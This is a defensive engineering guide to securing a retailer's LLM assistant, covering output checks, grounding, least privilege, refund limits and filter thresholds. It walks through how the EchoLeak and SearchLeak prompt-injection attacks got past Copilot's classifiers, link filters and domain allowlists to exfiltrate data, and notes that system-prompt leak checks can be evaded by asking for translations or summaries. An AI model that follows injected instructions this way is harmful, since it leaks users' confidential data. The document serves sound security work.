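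HITRUST suggests measuring the percentage of text output that the system encodes. The retailer could score 100% by encoding everything for web pages and still have an SQL injection flaw, because web encoding isn't designed to protect database commands. Its parcel labels would also show the name O'Neill as O&amp;#39;Neill. A more useful measure would count the routes from the model to other programs and the share of those routes that use the right protection for the receiving program.

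Encoding prevents the browser from running a customer's words as code, but readers may still mistake those words for the retailer's. myctrl.tools' *Prevent output vulnerabilities*, which covers the AIUC-1 control in detail, therefore suggests labelling third-party content. For example, the chat window can show text quoted from an e-mail in a marked box.

An engineer repairing such a fault will usually find the older names more helpful than a general term for bad AI output. MITRE's *CWE-1426*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers improper validation of generative AI output, but MITRE discourages using it to label real vulnerabilities.

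### Content the retailer does not permit

The AISVS draft requires classifiers to scan every response and block hate, harassment and sexual violence. A well-trained commercial model rarely produces such content when a customer asks about a kettle, so AIUC-1's category of out-of-scope output is probably more useful for the retailer. LatticeFlow gives political discussion and unsanctioned healthcare advice as examples of out-of-scope output.

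Blocking is not always the safest response to a high score. Suppose a customer writes that the cracked kettle has scalded their hand. If the model replies with first-aid advice, an out-of-scope classifier may flag it, but "I can only discuss orders" would be a poor substitute. The retailer can instead send a short reply, written in advance by a qualified person, that includes when to seek urgent help, and also refer the case to a clerk.

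The AISVS draft also calls for filter settings that vary by role or location where needed, for example stricter ones for children. To apply these, the retailer must know who is reading, and most shops don't know their customers' ages.

### Personal data and confidential material

The draft requires software to scan every reply for personal data, such as card numbers and e-mail addresses, and redact it before display. Taken literally, this would stop the assistant from confirming where it will send a returns label. HITRUST's exception for data that is "specifically required" is more practical, but the retailer must define it narrowly.

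Its software can compare each personal detail in a reply with the signed-in customer's record, then show the customer's own postcode, mask most of their e-mail address, and block anything that belongs to somebody else. Exposing one customer's data to another would be the more serious failure here, and AIUC-1 has a control specifically for it.

The masking log itself becomes a new store of personal data if it records "removed 14 Harbour Road from a reply". The draft requires the log to omit the redacted value, so the retailer records the type of detail, the time and the rule that found it.

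The draft requires the system to block or redact data marked confidential. The software can compare replies with the labelled staff page on compensation, but it would probably miss a paraphrase such as "we can usually go a bit higher if you push". The access tags on stored passages keep that page out of customers' searches, which is more reliable than trying to recognise its contents afterwards.

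### Leaked system instructions

Requirement 7.3.7 covers only replies that repeat parts of the system instructions word for word. Software can find these by looking for long runs of words that match the instructions. The search needs exceptions, because the instructions contain the refund policy and a correct reply may repeat it.

*V5. Secure LLM Integration* suggests a *canary token*, a meaningless word that developers put in the instructions and that should never appear in a reply. If it appears, the instructions have probably leaked. An attacker can avoid both checks by asking for a summary, translation or encoded copy of the instructions. The older draft also suggests checking that the reply is in the expected language and measuring its entropy (how unpredictable its characters are), which helps reveal encoded data. A Portuguese translation sent to a customer who writes in Portuguese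 would pass all these checks.

The retailer can accept this weakness as long as it keeps passwords and other secrets out of the instructions.

### EchoLeak and content that loads by itself

To show an image in a web page, a browser sends a request to the image's address. The address can include other text, which the server receiving the request can record. If a model writes a customer's order history into the address of an image on an attacker's server, the customer's browser sends the history to the attacker when it displays the reply, even if the customer clicks nothing.

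A flaw of this kind affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's e-mails and files. Aim Security researchers found it in January 2025, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how it worked. An outsider sent an e-mail containing instructions to the assistant. When the employee later asked a question, the assistant retrieved the e-mail along with internal documents. Its answer included an image whose address contained confidential information, and the employee's software requested the image automatically.

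The attack got around all three of Microsoft's relevant defences. The e-mail read like an ordinary business request, so the classifier for prompt injection missed it. A filter removed outside links from answers but missed some link formats. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of these hosted a Microsoft service that would fetch content from other addresses on request.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before the researchers published it in June, and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection being weaponised to take data from an AI product in real use, though this refers to the researchers' demonstration, since no theft is known. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, calls the method an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products that combine private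 data, malicious text and a way to send data out.

Such cases call for a separate requirement on automatic loading, because a content classifier would not flag an image address as offensive and a schema would accept it as text. Under draft requirement 7.3.8, developers must prevent model output from triggering automatic requests to attackers' servers, for instance by disabling automatic loading or restricting it to approved origins.

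Restricting the origins may not be enough. EchoLeak used an approved domain. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a second Copilot flaw that also used one, and Microsoft has fixed both. The domain in the second flaw belonged to a search engine that fetched images from addresses sent to it. Varonis recommends reviewing approved lists for services that do this. A company with a list of well-known domains could easily believe it meets 7.3.8 when it doesn't.

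The retailer has a simpler option because its assistant never needs to write a web address. The model outputs an identifier such as "returns-page", and ordinary software turns it into a link to the shop's own site. The chat window displays no images from replies. The clerk's review screen and e-mailed copies of the conversation must block them too, since either could load an image that the chat window blocked.

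### Matching claims to sources

*Grounding* means tying the claims in a reply to material the organisation trusts, such as a help page or an order record. The AISVS draft's grounding requirements start at Level 1, where a system that answers from retrieved documents must name its sources. The software must take these names from its own retrieval records, because a model can generate false citations.

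Bizzi's *Output handling (LLM02)*, one company's published rules for its product, includes a check that each citation points to a document that exists. This catches invented references, but not citations to real documents that don't support the claim. Level 3 of the AISVS draft addresses this by requiring software to trace each sourced claim to a particular retrieved passage and to flag unsupported claims before the customer gets the reply.

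The retailer's claim check has four steps:

1. Divide the reply into separate claims. "Your kettle arrived on 3 May and you have 30 days to return it" contains two.
2. Find the evidence for each claim, which is the order record for the delivery date and the returns page for the time limit.
3. Compare them. Ordinary code can compare dates and sums. For prose, a second model receives the claim and the passage and answers "supports", "contradicts" or "does not address".
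4. Send the reply only if the evidence supports every claim about money, deadlines or customers' rights. Pleasantries need no source.

The second model can also make mistakes, such as missing a condition that appears a few sentences later on the page. The evidence may also be out of date. If an old returns page stays in the vector database after the shop shortens its deadline, a reply can match its source and still mislead the customer. Each policy therefore needs an owner and an expiry date, and the check should reject expired pages.

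### A refund reply that passes nearly everything

A customer asks how long they have to return a pan for a refund. The returns page gives 30 days from delivery for refunds and 60 for exchanges. The model confuses the two and produces this:

```
{
  "order_number": "40718823",
  "topic": "refund_deadline",
  "days_allowed": 60,
  "source": "returns-page",
  "reply": "You can return the pan for a full refund within 60 days of delivery."
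}
```

The record passes the schema, which requires a whole number from 1 to 365 in the "days_allowed" field. It has no characters that would break the web page. The content is polite and on topic, and it contains no personal data, long extracts from the system instructions, links or images. The source is the right page, and the software confirms that it retrieved that page for this question. A crude word comparison also finds "within 60 days of delivery" on that page.

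The system could meet the AISVS draft's Level 1 and Level 2 requirements and still send this reply. One Level 2 requirement is to flag confident factual statements that the model makes without first checking them with a relevant tool, but the assistant did search the help pages. Another is to block answers with low confidence scores, and this reply might score 0.94. The requirement to match each claim to a passage is at Level 3, above the retailer's target, but the retailer should still adopt it for statements about refunds.

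Looking up the deadline takes less computation here than running a second model. The retailer keeps its 30-day refund deadline in a small table of policies. Software compares the "days_allowed" field with the table, finds 60 instead of 30, and rejects the record. A schema that accepted only 30 would work as well for that field, but the model could then put 30 in the field and leave 60 in the sentence.

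It is therefore better for the model to identify only the topic, such as "refund_deadline", and for software to insert a sentence that staff have approved, with the number from the table. The reply may sound a little stiff, and somebody has to maintain the table. But a shop probably has only a few dozen policies where a mistake would cost money, and the claim check can cover the rest. The model could still choose the wrong topic, so the sentence should name what it covers, as in "For refunds, you have 30 days from delivery."

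### The Air Canada ruling

Air Canada has already had to pay for a similar mistake. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned Jake Moffatt, who booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on the airline's website suggested that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but airline staff later told Moffatt that this was not allowed.

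According to a summary from the law firm Lerners, the chatbot told customers to apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page that said the policy did not cover retroactive applications. Moffatt did not read that page. The answer cited the correct source but contradicted it, so it would have passed a check that only required a citation.

Air Canada argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure for requesting the fare. Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability* also reports that the tribunal said the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and rejected that argument. Thompson's *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (2024) explains that the airline owed the chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal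 awarded $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

As Business Law Today points out, this was not a court decision, and it does not bind courts in Leeds or Cork. Its reasoning is still relevant to how a shop designs its replies. The tribunal held that consumers cannot be expected to check one part of a website against another, so a link or a line such as "please verify this information" may not protect the shop much. Because the finding depended on reasonable care, records of a working claim check might help the shop defend itself.

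### Confidence scores

At Level 1, the AISVS draft requires systems to estimate how reliable each answer is. At Level 2, it requires them to automatically block answers that score below a set threshold or switch to a fallback. This works only if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the answers that score 0.9 are right.

Many scores don't measure whether an answer is true. The probability a model assigns to its words measures how likely that wording is in context, and "within 60 days" is very likely in a sentence about returns, even if the actual limit is different. When the model rates its own answer, the rating is prone to much the same errors as the answer.

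Suppose the retailer's clerks review 1,000 replies that scored 0.9 or more and find that 850 are right. Of the 600 about deliveries, 570 are right (95%), but of the 400 about returns, only 280 are (70%). A fallback set at 0.9 would have let all 150 wrong replies through. The overall accuracy of 85% also hides the lower accuracy on returns, so the retailer needs to measure each topic separately and shouldn't rely on the score for questions about returns.

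For high-risk answers, Level 3 of the draft requires an additional check by an independent mechanism. Its examples include comparison with a trusted source, fixed rules and review by a separately supplied model. The policy table is one such mechanism, and it does not need a probability. A model from a second supplier is less independent than it appears, because both models may have learned the same common mistake from the web.

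Under the draft, the user interface should also show either a confidence score or a summary of the reasoning for important decisions. Given the figures above, labelling a reply about returns "94% confident" would make matters worse, while "Based on the returns page, updated 2 November" would give the customer something to check.

### Text that arrives before the check is finished

Most chat products *stream* their replies, displaying words as the model produces them. Customers like this because they can start reading after half a second instead of waiting, say, six seconds for the whole reply. But by the time software can check the complete text, the customer has read most of it.

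SearchLeak shows that the delay can also defeat a security check. Copilot's software made HTML in the answer harmless by displaying it as plain text, but only after the model had finished. The browser displayed the unfinished answer and requested an image in it, and The Next Web reports that this request had already left by the time the software neutralised the output. Varonis concludes that software must sanitise streamed text at the moment of display. This is feasible because software can encode a character without knowing how the sentence ends.

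Other checks need more text. The software can hold back each sentence until the classifiers and masking rules have processed it, and carry the last few words into the next check in case a phone number or tag spans the boundary. Checking one sentence at a time adds a short pause and fails when the meaning depends on what follows, as in "You can have a full refund. This applies only to unopened items."

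FINOS requires validation before output reaches users, and the AISVS draft requires software to flag unsupported claims before it serves the response. Displaying a reply and withdrawing it later meets neither requirement. The retailer therefore streams ordinary conversation sentence by sentence, but holds any reply about money, deadlines or rights until every check is complete. It displays a fixed line, "I'm checking our policy", during the wait.

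### Fallbacks and human review

When a reply fails a check, the cheapest remedy is often to have the software report which check failed to the model and request a new version. One retry is a sensible limit, because each further attempt adds cost and another chance that an imperfect detector will miss a bad reply. Software should not retry after a suspected attack, since the attacker's text is still in the context.

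If the retry also fails, or if a check breaks or times out, the retailer sends the customer a fallback message that staff wrote in advance. A message such as "I couldn't confirm that, so a colleague will reply by tomorrow" is accurate only if a colleague does reply by then. The draft requires logs to record the specific error when a reply fails the format check, which helps staff tell whether the schema or the model is at fault.

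If the checks sent 2% of 100,000 daily replies to clerks, and each review took three minutes, human review would take 100 hours of staff time a day. Approved sentences and policy lookups reduce that load, so the clerks can focus on unusual cases such as an injury, a legal threat or a promise of compensation that no policy covers.

AIUC-1 leaves the timing of review open. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a requirement for a system that flags high-risk outputs for human review. According to myctrl.tools' *Flag high risk outputs*, this control is optional and on a 12-month cycle. Its core parts are written criteria for high-risk output and an automatic way to detect it, while assigned reviewers and target response times are supplementary. A company could therefore send a risky reply, alert a clerk, and have it reviewed the next morning. That may be too late for a false promise about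 a refund, because the customer could already have relied on it. The retailer holds these replies until a clerk decides whether to send them.

The fallback message also has to fit what the system has already done. If the payment software has refunded £39 and a check then blocks the confirmation, a general apology would lead the customer to ask again and perhaps receive a second refund. The software should look up the payment status and include it in the message: "We have refunded £39. A colleague will answer the rest of your question."

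## Limiting what the system can do

A tool call to refund £39 on a kettle order looks the same whether the customer's kettle is cracked or an attacker has fooled the model. It fits the schema, contains nothing offensive and may match a real order, so it passes checks on its wording. The harm comes when the payment software carries out the refund. Even if the filters miss an attack, the retailer can limit the harm by deciding in advance what the assistant may do, to whose orders, and for how much money.

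The frameworks of 2026 give these limits more weight because the systems have changed. In an article from the software security company ReversingLabs, Jeremy London of Keeper Security recalls that early language-model applications were mostly chat windows or single-step tools. By 2026, agents with memory, file access and permission to act had become the norm. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth adds in the same article that permissions can be deterministic even though the model isn't.

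### The evidence behind the 2026 Top 10

*Excessive agency* rose from sixth to third in OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026, published on 3 August. Respan (2026), which sells testing software for agents, summarises it as a weakness that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output lead to damaging actions, whatever made the model malfunction. It has three causes. The first is excessive functionality, such as a tool that can cancel orders when it only needs to read them. The second is excessive permissions, such as a tool that only reads records but logs in with an account that can change and delete them. The third is excessive autonomy, such as a system that issues a large refund without anybody confirming it.

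Earlier editions relied on a vote among practitioners. For this edition, the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for classifiers to sort. The vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders feared that giving the incidents more weight could let a single noisy year of data override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

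The two sources differed most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote, near the top in the incident record and seventh overall. Prompt injection ranked higher in the vote than in the incident record. It stayed first overall, though on incidents alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the OWASP document attributes the low incident count to a "defense effect", in which teams defend against prompt injection so heavily that fewer clean exploits reach a public database.

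That is plausible, but the count would be the same if prompt injection were rarer than practitioners fear. Invicti goes further and concludes that low counts mean the defences are working, which the data can't establish either.

The published weights don't fully explain the order. If OWASP had averaged ranks, prompt injection (first in the vote, eleventh or lower in the record) would have scored at least

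¾ × 1 + ¼ × 11 = 3.5

and finished behind sensitive information disclosure, which is second on the list and on which the two sources closely agree. OWASP presumably combined scores instead, so that a large lead in the vote could make up for a thin record. "Incident" is also a loose word here, because a vulnerability database can include flaws that researchers found before any attacker used them, as happened with EchoLeak.

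Excessive agency's high ranking depends less on these choices, since both the vote and the record support it. The record shows where things go wrong, but not whether tighter permissions would have prevented the damage. The project's central advice, to build the system so that "nothing important breaks" when the model is fooled, still rests mainly on engineering reasoning.

The list's identifiers have changed, so LLM06 means excessive agency in a 2025 test report and unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing and money) in a 2026 one. The list covers the model as a component of an application, while a separate list from OWASP (2025), the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, covers models that act through tools. The retailer's assistant answers questions and pays out money, so its engineers need both lists.

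### A separate identity with few permissions

If the assistant logs in with a manager's account, it gets all the manager's permissions, and the log can't show which of them issued a refund. The assistant should have its own account, with a named owner. VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* reports that OWASP similarly calls for clear ownership, permissions and lifecycle controls for agent identities.

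*Least privilege* means giving that account only the rights each operation needs. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the previous edition, warns against the common shortcut of connecting a tool meant to read one user's documents through an account that can open everyone's. The retailer's software instead gets a token for each conversation, which lasts ten minutes and covers only the signed-in customer's orders. It requests these tokens with the key that the scoping record requires it to change every 30 days, and it passes neither the key nor the token to the model.

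If an e-mail causes the model to request refunds on every open order in the shop, the order database rejects all of them except any for this customer's own orders. This limit works without determining whether the e-mail was an attack. According to Hayes, the benefit of such a limit is that what would have been a breach is only recorded in a log.

The decision to allow an action also belongs outside the model. OWASP advises developers to put authorisation in the downstream system and to apply *complete mediation*, which means checking every request against the policy, even if a similar one has already passed. System instructions to give refunds only within 30 days help the model answer customers correctly, but they don't stop a payment on day 31, so the payment software has to check the date.

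This check should happen immediately before payment. Otherwise a clerk could refund the kettle by telephone while the assistant's request waits in a queue, and the customer could be paid twice. Respan's summary of the 2026 entry recommends a policy engine that checks a privileged call again when it executes.

### Tools, arguments and isolation

The retailer gives the assistant three tools, which look up an order, request a refund, and hand the conversation to a clerk. The assistant has no general-purpose tool, such as "run a database query" or "open a web address", because nobody could list in advance everything such a tool might do.

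Each tool also accepts only certain arguments. For a refund, the order must belong to the customer, and the amount must be above zero and no more than the price paid, less any earlier refund. The payment software returns the money to the original card, so the tool takes no argument for the destination. A customer who needs the money sent elsewhere signs in and fills in an ordinary web form, which goes to a clerk.

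The polite Portuguese e-mail finally fails here because none of the three tools can change a refund account, even if the model treats everything in the e-mail as true.

*Isolation* limits the damage if a tool itself breaks. The program that opens customers' photographs handles files from strangers, so the retailer runs it in a sandbox, a confined environment with no network connection or access to the payment software. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP suggests sandboxing to restrict a model's access to networks, internal services and APIs, which also makes it harder to send out stolen data.

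### Budgets for steps and money

Agents can do harm by repeating actions. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security, quoted by ReversingLabs, points out that one request may trigger dozens or hundreds of operations, as the agent retries failed steps and each one calls other services. An attacker can cause this, or an agent can get stuck in a loop.

Limiting the number of messages doesn't control the cost. Suppose an attacker finds a question that makes the assistant search the help pages 200 times, at a total cost of £2, and sends it once a minute. The attacker stays within a limit of one message a minute but costs the retailer £2,880 a day. A ceiling of 5p per message would reduce that to £72 a day.

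Cohen recommends budgets for each user and session, limits on steps and tool calls, timeouts, caps on simultaneous operations, and *circuit breakers*, which halt abnormal consumption before it spreads to connected systems. The retailer allows eight tool calls, 20 seconds and 5p per message. The assistant can't raise these limits. When it reaches one, ordinary software ends the run and passes the conversation to a clerk.

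### The refund policy

The retailer's rule, which the payment software enforces, has these amounts:

| Condition | What the payment software does |
|---|---|
| The order belongs to somebody else, or the sum exceeds what remains of the price paid | Refuses |
| Refunds on the order total £50 or less, delivery was within 30 days, and the money returns to the original card | Accepts automatically, pays after one hour |
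| Refunds on the order total more than £50 and up to £500 | Waits for a clerk |
| Refunds on the order total more than £500 | Waits for a clerk and a manager |
| The customer would receive more than £100 in automatic refunds within 30 days | Waits for a clerk |
| Delivery was more than 30 days ago, or the money would go to another account | Waits for a clerk |
| Automatic refunds across the shop reach £2,500 in an hour or £20,000 in a day | Pauses them all, freezes the queue, calls the payments manager |
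| A check breaks or times out | Pays nothing, tells a clerk |

If more than one row applies, the system follows the strictest one. The £50 limit applies to the total claimed on an order, because an attacker who discovers it could otherwise claim £90 for a pan by splitting the claim in two. Late claims go to a clerk rather than being refused outright, because customers with faulty goods may still have legal rights after the shop's deadline.

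Once the limits are set, the retailer can work out the most it could lose in a day. Suppose the assistant normally makes 540 automatic refunds a day, averaging £22, or about £11,900. If all 100 daily attacks fooled the model, and each came from a different customer with suitable orders, the limit per customer would hold the loss to £10,000. The daily cap would stop payments once the attackers had taken about £8,100. If that is still too much, the retailer can lower a limit without retraining anything.

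The policy also covers mistakes that no attacker caused. A model that misreads a price can't refund more than the customer paid. But the policy provides no way to check whether the £39 kettle is cracked, so a customer who lies about it will probably get the refund, as they might from a busy clerk.

### Human approval and approval fatigue

The assistant handles 600 refund requests a day, including 60 above £50. At three minutes per review, having a person approve every refund may seem safer but would take 30 hours of staff time a day, compared with three hours for only those above £50.

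Cost is only part of the problem. If three of the 600 requests are fraudulent, a clerk sees 199 honest requests for each fraudulent one. People who approve almost every request tend to stop reading them. This is *approval fatigue*, and an attacker can make it worse by sending a stream of harmless requests first. Automation bias, which Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mentions, also makes the clerk less likely to check, because the clerk sees that the assistant has already recommended the refund.

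Larry Maccherone of Lumenize, quoted by ReversingLabs, has a broader objection. He fears that security staff who hear "contain the damage" will add another gate or approval step, even though an agent's behaviour is new on every run and so can't be approved in advance. He thinks the cure for excessive agency is "more agency — pointed at the right thing." He would rather have fast feedback, so that the system can detect a failure, find the cause and adapt.

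Maccherone is right about approvals, but the argument is weaker against fixed limits. A developer can block payments over £50 without predicting how the model will behave. Feedback also comes only after the first failure, which is acceptable for a badly worded reply but expensive for a payment that can't be recovered.

Automatic limits are fast and consistent, but they apply the same rule whether a claim is plausible or absurd. A clerk can notice that the photograph shows a different kettle. It therefore makes sense to save human review for cases where it can change the result. Orca Security, a cloud security company, suggests sorting actions into tiers by how reversible they are. Under this scheme, the assistant could reserve a replacement kettle without asking, because staff can cancel the reservation, but a large bank transfer would need a person's approval.

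An approval should also apply only to the exact action the clerk saw. Otherwise the clerk might approve a £60 refund and the model might then request £600. The retailer prevents this in four steps:

1. The payment software fixes the order number, item, sum and destination, and shows them to the clerk from its own records. The model's summary of the case appears separately, marked as unverified.
2. When the clerk approves, the approval software computes a short code from those four values and signs it with a key that the assistant doesn't have.
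3. Before paying, the payment software computes the code again. A difference of one penny produces another code, and the payment fails.
4. The approval works once and expires after 24 hours, so nobody can use it for a second refund.

OWASP's 2025 entry places the approval routine inside the tool that performs the action. A confirmation step in the chat window won't prevent an unapproved payment if the model can reach the payment software by another route.

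### Reversal and shutdown

The policy delays each refund by an hour so that staff can cancel it, because money is hard to recover once it reaches someone's card. The delay is as long as the period covered by the hourly cap, so if a burst of fraudulent requests reaches £2,500 within an hour, the software freezes the queue before any of that money has left. The assistant must tell customers that their refund is on its way rather than complete. Each payment also includes the number of the conversation that caused it, so staff who find a fault can list every refund it affected.

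The delay helps little against an attacker who takes £40 a day from each of several accounts. Those payments leave before anyone looks.

A shutdown has to take effect where the system's actions happen. The retailer's switch revokes the assistant's key, cancels its current tokens and freezes the refund queue. The assistant can still answer questions about returns, and the chat window shows a fixed notice that a colleague will handle refunds. Orca recommends that a stop mechanism have an owner. The payments manager owns this one, and a deputy covers nights so that someone authorized to use the switch is awake if an alarm goes off.

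### The matching AISVS requirements

Most of these controls correspond to chapter 9 of AISVS. The objective in an OWASP copy of the chapter, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, is that agents must perform only "authorized, intended, and bounded actions". This copy may differ in places from version 1.0. The table matches the retailer's controls to the copy's main parts and to two parts that Beard lists for version 1.0.

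| AISVS chapter 9 | The retailer's control |
|---|---|
| C9.1: limits on recursion, concurrency and cost, with a safe halt | Eight tool calls, 20 seconds and 5p per message |
| Explicit authorisation | Checks in the order database and payment software |
| Sandboxed execution | The isolated program that opens photographs |
| Cryptographic identity and a tamper-evident audit trail | The assistant's own key, changed every 30 days (v1.0-C9.4.3), and a log it can't edit |
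| Message security | Signed requests between the assistant's software and the payment software |
| Gates that check intentions and constraints | The refund policy |
| Human approval for high-impact actions | A clerk above £50, a manager as well above £500 |
| Kill switch | Revoked key and frozen queue |

Chapter 10 adds requirements for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), such as screening tool responses. The retailer's scoping record excludes the chapter, but that could change quickly. An MCP server gives the model a list of tools with descriptions, and both the tools and their descriptions may change after installation. Invicti warns that every new server connection adds text that the model reads without a trust boundary.

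If the retailer connects a parcel company's MCP server, it should approve the tools one by one, block any added later, and give the server a key that works only for parcels. A tracking message with an instruction to refund an order might still mislead the model, but the refund policy would apply as before.

### The Agent Control Standard

The retailer can put rules wherever it likes because it wrote its own payment software, but a company that buys an agent platform may find no suitable place for them. Microsoft observes that general-purpose policy engines reliably determine whether an action is authorised, but don't specify when in an agent's run they should be consulted. Enforcement ends up scattered across system instructions, application code and classifiers.

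The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is an attempt to fix this. According to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, it defines how agent platforms expose *middleware hooks* (points at which outside software can inspect a run and intervene) and how safety policies work through them. The policies are declarative: they state conditions and results instead of containing code for one platform, so a company should be able to keep them when it changes supplier. BriefGlance's *Agent Control Standard Unveils Open Framework for AI Agent Governance* lists three layers: Instrument for enforcing policies, Trace for recording what agents did, and Inspect for maintaining an up-to-date inventory of agents.

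For the retailer, a hook could pause the run before each refund request, check the order and the amount against the policy, and continue only if the policy allows the refund. But a hook works only on calls that pass through the platform. A forgotten script that contacts the payment software directly would bypass it, so the final check should stay in the payment software.

According to Forkast, ACS was originally developed by Zenity, a company that sells security for agents. Version 0.1.0 came out on 27 May 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use it, and OWASP (2026) announced in September that it had received the standard as a donation. There is little public evidence of adoption. Fogel (2026) writes that Pillar Security is adopting ACS across its platform, but Pillar is a founding contributor.

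The launch announcement on Business Wire states that no single company owns or controls the specification, but two of its coordinators, Rock Lambros and Michael Bargury, work for Zenity. Cyber Security News also names Lambros as a project lead of the 2026 Top 10. Because the Top 10's advice to contain agents and the standard for containing them come partly from the same people, neither is an independent endorsement of the other, though this overlap doesn't count against the standard's design.

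ACS is also the abbreviation for Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, which has a similar purpose. Forkast expects the efforts of OWASP, NIST and the Agentic AI Foundation to converge, although they are not formally coordinated. That looks optimistic when two specifications are already called ACS. A contract that says "must comply with ACS" may lead to a dispute over which one the buyer meant. For now, the buyer would do better to ask whether the platform can pause before every tool call and apply a decision made outside it.

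### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the US Secret Service attribute the theft to a North Korean group. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the exchange's own account, which includes a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools.

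Accounts differ on what the AI tool did. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on wallets, the systems that hold the keys to the currency. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that the attackers had compromised engineers' computers for months and used the tool to move from those computers to the wallet systems.

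They differ even more on how much it mattered. In their headlines, Landymore (2026) blames staff who produced software by describing it to an AI (*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*), while Constantin blames the interview.

On the reported facts, the AI tool was probably not decisive. Fake recruiters and tampered downloads are old methods, and attackers with months inside engineers' computers might have found another way to the wallets, though that is a guess. The theft is therefore weak evidence that AI tools cause losses on this scale. But the tool was part of the route the attackers used, which is good evidence that an internal tool needs the same narrow permissions as a customer-facing one.

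A limit on payments might have mattered more than any change to the tool. Radar Digital reports that the unauthorised withdrawals continued for nearly four hours, which works out at about $1.6 billion an hour. A cap like the retailer's hourly one applies whether the thief uses an AI tool, a stolen password or a bribed engineer. EconoTimes reports that Binance said it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October, but that doesn't mean the stolen money was recovered.

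A cap would have helped only if the attackers couldn't raise it, and attackers who have reached the wallet systems may be able to change the settings there. The retailer has the same weakness on a smaller scale because its developers use an AI coding tool that can edit most of the shop's software. It therefore keeps the refund policy in a separate data store that the coding tool can read but not change, and two people outside the development team must approve any change to the amount in the policy.

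## Setting thresholds and combining checks

The refund policy limits each customer to £100 in automatic refunds within 30 days. The retailer can use this limit to work out what it would lose to an attack the filters miss, and therefore how strict the filters should be.

The frameworks leave this calculation to the organisation. FINOS asks for controls that "detect and block" malicious input, and LatticeFlow's summary of AIUC-1 uses the wording "intercept and block". A filter that stops one attack in ten fits both descriptions, as does one that stops nine in ten but also blocks half the customers. *C07 モデル動作、出力制御、安全保証 (Model Behavior, Output Control & Safety Assurance)*, the output chapter of the AISVS draft, requires an alert when the rate of safety violations passes a defined threshold, but the organisation has to define it.

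### Pricing the two mistakes

For any threshold, the expected cost per day is

cost = A × m × C_miss + H × f × C_false

where A is the number of attacks, m the share of them that the filter misses, H the number of harmless messages, and f the share of those that it flags. C_miss and C_false are the costs of one missed attack and one false alarm.

The retailer sets C_miss at £100, the most that a fooled assistant could pay out to one customer. A flagged message takes a clerk three minutes, which costs about £1, and a few customers give up while they wait, which adds an average of 50p. C_false is therefore £1.50. With 100 attacks and 99,900 harmless messages a day, three candidate thresholds compare like this (the error rates are invented too):

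| Threshold | Attacks missed | Harmless messages flagged | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25 | 200 (0.2%) | £2,800 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 999 (1%) | £2,499 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 3,996 (4%) | £6,294 |

A threshold of 0.8 costs the least, though not by much. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 catches 15 more attacks but raises 799 more false alarms, so it saves money only if the average missed attack costs more than £80. If half the missed attacks fail to fool the model, that average is £50 and the retailer should use 0.9. Halving the refund limit for each customer would have the same effect. Tight limits on actions therefore let a company set a higher threshold and inconvenience fewer customers.

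*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same logic to the decision to release a model, and expresses it as a rule about evidence:

τ = 1 / (L × O)

L is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, here about 67. O is the odds that a message is an attack before anyone examines it, here 1 to 999. These values give a τ of about 15, so a message is worth flagging if its features are at least 15 times as common among attacks as among harmless messages. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 flags another 15% of the attacks and 0.8% of the harmless messages, a ratio of nearly 19, so the extra flags are worthwhile. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.6 gives a ratio of just over 2, so those extra flags are not.

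The £100 covers only refunds. The harm from a leaked home address has no such limit, and some duties don't allow this kind of trade-off. The EU's ban on nudification, for example, requires safeguards that reliably prevent the material, so a provider could hardly defend a filter that often missed it by showing that complaints cost little. In such cases the organisation should set the highest miss rate it can justify, then look for the filter with the fewest false alarms at that rate.

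### Why most alarms are false

At 0.8, the filter catches 90 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flags 999 harmless messages. Its *precision*, the share of alarms that are real, is

90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%

When harmless messages outnumber attacks by 999 to one, a guardrail with "90% detection, 1% false positives" flags about 11 harmless messages for every attack it catches. This surprises people who have read those figures on a product page, even though both figures are correct.

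Precision therefore depends on the traffic as much as on the filter. If attackers sent 1,000 of the day's 100,000 messages, the same filter at the same threshold would produce 900 true alarms and 990 false ones, raising its precision to 48%. The false positive rate matters just as much. In *StepShield* (2026), where about 8% of the cases were real violations, roughly 60% of one monitor's alerts were correct, compared with 9% for another that flagged most harmless cases.

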